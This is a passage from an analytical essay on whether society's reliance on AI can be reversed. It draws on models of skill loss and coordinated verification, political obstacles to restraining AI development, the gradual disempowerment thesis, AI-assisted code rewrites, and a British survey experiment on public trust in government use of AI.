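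Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a person who uses AI may do better at first but will eventually do worse than if they had never used it. This result depends on the model's assumption that anyone who keeps practising becomes perfect, which few caseworkers or doctors do. In the example, full delegation to the stronger AI leaves an error of 0.04, a quarter of the person's starting error, which would satisfy an employer who cared only about results. The finding about lost skill does not depend on the assumption that practice makes people perfect.

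Huang and Vishnoi tried several variations of the model, and the same two end states appeared in each. In one variation, people learn something by studying the AI's answers, so those who delegate everything keep some of their skill. In another, people overestimate the AI, and more of them end up dependent on it. The model is meant to show what kinds of behaviour are possible, and its settings do not come from measurements of real people. Huang and Vishnoi explain that researchers could estimate the settings by recording how much work people delegate and regularly giving them test tasks without AI.

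The Norwegian trial partly tests one assumption. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, yet showed no clear decline after it was removed. But they kept practising throughout, because the software only marked the screen and they had to examine every patient themselves. A caseworker who approves a finished decision gets much less practice and may be more like the person in the model.

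### When everyone else delegates

Someone who wants to keep checking an AI system's work may also find it costly if colleagues do not. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts an equation from Brian Arthur's work on competing technologies to describe this. In Arthur's version, the value of an option to each user is a fixed amount plus a bonus that grows with the number of other users. Hila replaces the fixed amount with quality divided by effort:

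*U* = *P*(*n*) / *C* + *rn*

Here *U* is the value of a way of working to one person, *n* is the number of people who work that way, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort required, and *r* is the benefit of working the same way as one other person. Hila's main change is to make quality depend on *n*. Quality may rise at first as more people delegate, but beyond some point it falls because errors spread and fewer people can recognise them.

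Suppose 100 analysts can each either check everything an AI writes or pass it on unread. Checking gives a quality of 9 for an effort of 3. Passing work on unread takes an effort of 2 and gives a quality of 8 when few analysts do it, but only 5 when they all do, because each report repeats the mistakes in earlier ones. Let *r* be 0.02.

If all 100 analysts pass work on unread, each gets 5/2 + 2, or 4.5. An analyst who goes back to checking alone gets 9/3 + 0.02, or about 3, because nobody else is working the same way. So nobody will switch alone, although each would get 9/3 + 2, or 5, if they all switched together.

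Hila describes the general problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by delegating carelessly whatever the others do. The problem is easier to solve with these figures, because an analyst who stops checking while everyone else continues gets only about 4. The office mainly needs a manager to set a date for everyone to start checking. Hila also expects rules and audits to help. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that quality falls as delegation spreads. If AI systems improve faster than errors accumulate, quality could keep rising.

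Peterson (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, using a formal model of government. In the model, officials under pressure to save money expand automation, and their successors inherit procedures that are hard to undo.

### Political obstacles to giving up AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain the development of more powerful AI if they later decide they must. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt. Most of the paper concerns technical obstacles, such as untraceable AI chips, but it also lists five political ones. Three are international, such as states refusing to let others verify what they are doing. The other two are society's dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies.

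As companies, armies and households come to depend on AI in their routines, the immediate disadvantages of restraining it become larger and more visible. Investors are already building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, which gives them a reliance interest in continued development. Many people may also support AI because it helps to cure diseases or keeps them company. Barnett expects this obstacle to restraint to be hard to reverse once formed, though job losses and misuse could turn opinion against AI.

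Dependence on AI is less of an obstacle to stopping the development of new models than to giving up existing ones. Barnett's plan would ban large training runs but let people keep using the systems they already have, partly to make the ban politically easier. A hospital that relies on today's AI to read scans would lose nothing immediately under such a ban, but it would lose a great deal if a government withdrew the AI itself. Investors who had bet on future models would be hurt in both cases.

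AI companies are themselves an obstacle. The people who run them tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain personally from building it, so Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint and perhaps use their systems to persuade the public. They have already spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political groups, opposes candidates who favour what it considers excessive regulation. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

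The industry is divided, though. In February 2026 Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The airlines were also divided when Congress abolished their regulator. These sums indicate how much companies care about AI law, but they don't measure how much influence the companies have gained. Most of the argument is also about rules for developers, and there is little sign so far that companies are spending money on elections to stop a public agency from returning work to its staff. The insurers in Medicare Advantage are an example of how that could change once a large share of an industry's income comes from one public programme. Barnett rates company influence as reversible.

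Barnett points out that once a developer has publicly released an AI model, no government can be confident that every copy is gone. A trained model is a set of files, and the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The older delegations did not pose this problem. When Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, it could be sure that the board had closed. An agency can still stop using a model itself, but this uncertainty matters when a government needs everyone to stop, for example because criminals or hostile states could use the model to cause serious harm.

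### If governments need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that people might lose the ability to take power back as institutions come to depend on them less. In their view, economies and governments have served ordinary people fairly well partly because employers need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does more and more of this work, institutions will have less need to keep people satisfied, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

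They also expect changes in one area to speed up changes in others. A company that replaces its workers with AI may spend some of the profits on lobbying for laws that make it easier for other companies to do the same. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies may listen to them more than to voters. By the time most people object, they might no longer have enough influence to change this.

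The other arguments in this section assume that a government or electorate could stop using AI if it accepted the consequences. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the public, the principal in this delegation, could become less able to make that decision. If they are right, reliance on AI would be harder to undo than reliance on an insurer or a regulator, because those arrangements left voters with most of their usual influence.

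No country has replaced most of its workers, so there is no direct evidence of whether citizens would keep their political influence if that happened. The nearest precedents are states that live on oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Pensioners are another counterexample. Most of them do not work or serve in the military, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their benefits. Their votes count as much as those of workers. But today's pensioners live in countries that still depend on their other citizens, so their position may not show what would happen if a country depended on hardly anyone.

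### Cheaper ways to switch

AI is easier to leave than older arrangements for several reasons. The most obvious is that rival models can replace one another, as they did when the Pentagon changed suppliers in about seven months. A country that leaves the European Union has no competing union nearby to join. Open models also make customers less dependent on the developer. Their copies can't be recalled, even if the model is dangerous, so a customer with its own copy can keep using it whatever the developer does.

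AI can also reduce the cost of rebuilding software, which has long been one of the larger switching costs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. Claude rewrote its roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days with one engineer supervising. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. The engineer who led the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

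Both examples come from companies with a reason to advertise the result, because Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, and GitHub sells Copilot. Still, large programs changed languages in days or months, which would have been very unusual a few years ago.

Cheaper rebuilding could also keep a switch worthwhile for longer. In the earlier example, where the cost of switching started at 20 million and rose by 20 million a year, a switch that saved 100 million was no longer worthwhile after four years. If AI halved both the starting cost and the annual increase, the limit would be nine years, which would give an agency more time to correct a mistake.

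For most public systems, AI would not halve the total effort of switching, because writing code is only part of the job. Suppose a state needs 48 months to replace its benefits software, including 16 months of programming. The other 32 go on agreeing the rules, moving old records, testing and training staff. If AI cut the programming time by nine tenths, the project would still take almost 34 months. Sumner and GitHub were also rewriting programs that their own organisations understood well, and they could compare the new versions with the originals. A state agency may have decades-old rules in code that no current employee has read, although AI could help to find and explain them.

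These savings also apply mainly to changes that end with the agency using AI, such as leaving an old computer system or a rival supplier. AI can help less when an agency wants to return decisions to people, though it can write manuals and training exercises for new caseworkers. And if staff never understood the code that an AI system wrote for them, they may need AI to maintain it.

### Public distrust

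People who dislike depending on AI may stop governments from delegating so much in the first place. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 1,198 people in Britain. Each person read three short descriptions of how the government handles a task, one each on tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions.

For each task, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of five descriptions. One described human officials doing the work. Another described AI doing it and emphasised the benefits. The other three described the same benefits but added a drawback: that the state would become dependent on AI and lose its human expertise, that people could not effectively challenge the decisions, or that nobody could see how the AI reached them. After each description, people answered questions about their trust in government, whether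 they felt they were losing control, and whether the state should use more or less AI.

| Version | Average sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but opaque | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but the state becomes dependent | 5.43 |

The share of people who scored above the midpoint for lost control rose from 45.4 per cent when the description involved human officials to 81.6 per cent when it involved a beneficial AI system and mentioned dependence. Wuttke and colleagues also give 45.4 per cent as the share of the first group who wanted more AI, so one of the two figures may be an error, but the averages show a large increase too. Replacing officials with the AI system raised the average by about 0.4 points, and mentioning dependence accounted for most of the increase,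 raising it by another 0.9.

When people read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on the same scale, even as their sense of control declined. When a description included one of the three drawbacks, trust fell below its level with human officials, and between 66 and 71 per cent of people wanted the state to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". A government adopts AI because it works. The public approves at first, but support falls as people learn what the state has given up. This would be self-undermining feedback, like the feedback that weakened airline regulation. The case would differ from that of Medicare Advantage, whose members seldom see what the programme costs everyone else.

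But the experiment tested reactions to a description, and people who live with an arrangement may respond differently. Participants spent a few minutes reading that dependence was a problem and then answered questions about it. Someone who has received benefits on time from an AI system for five years may never think about whether officials could still do the job. GPT-4o's users knew how much they depended on it and campaigned to keep it, but they had chosen the model, and nobody chooses the system that decides their bail. Citizens may well defend AI that helps them but resent being judged by it.

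Distrust also has to come early to make much difference. If the public objects while an agency still has its caseworkers, ministers can easily cancel the project. If it objects ten years later, ministers may be just as eager to reverse the decision, but the agency would have to train new caseworkers first. An agency could try to prevent both problems by having caseworkers decide a fixed share of claims without AI and publishing the results. Wuttke and colleagues did not test whether a promise to do this would restore people's sense of control.
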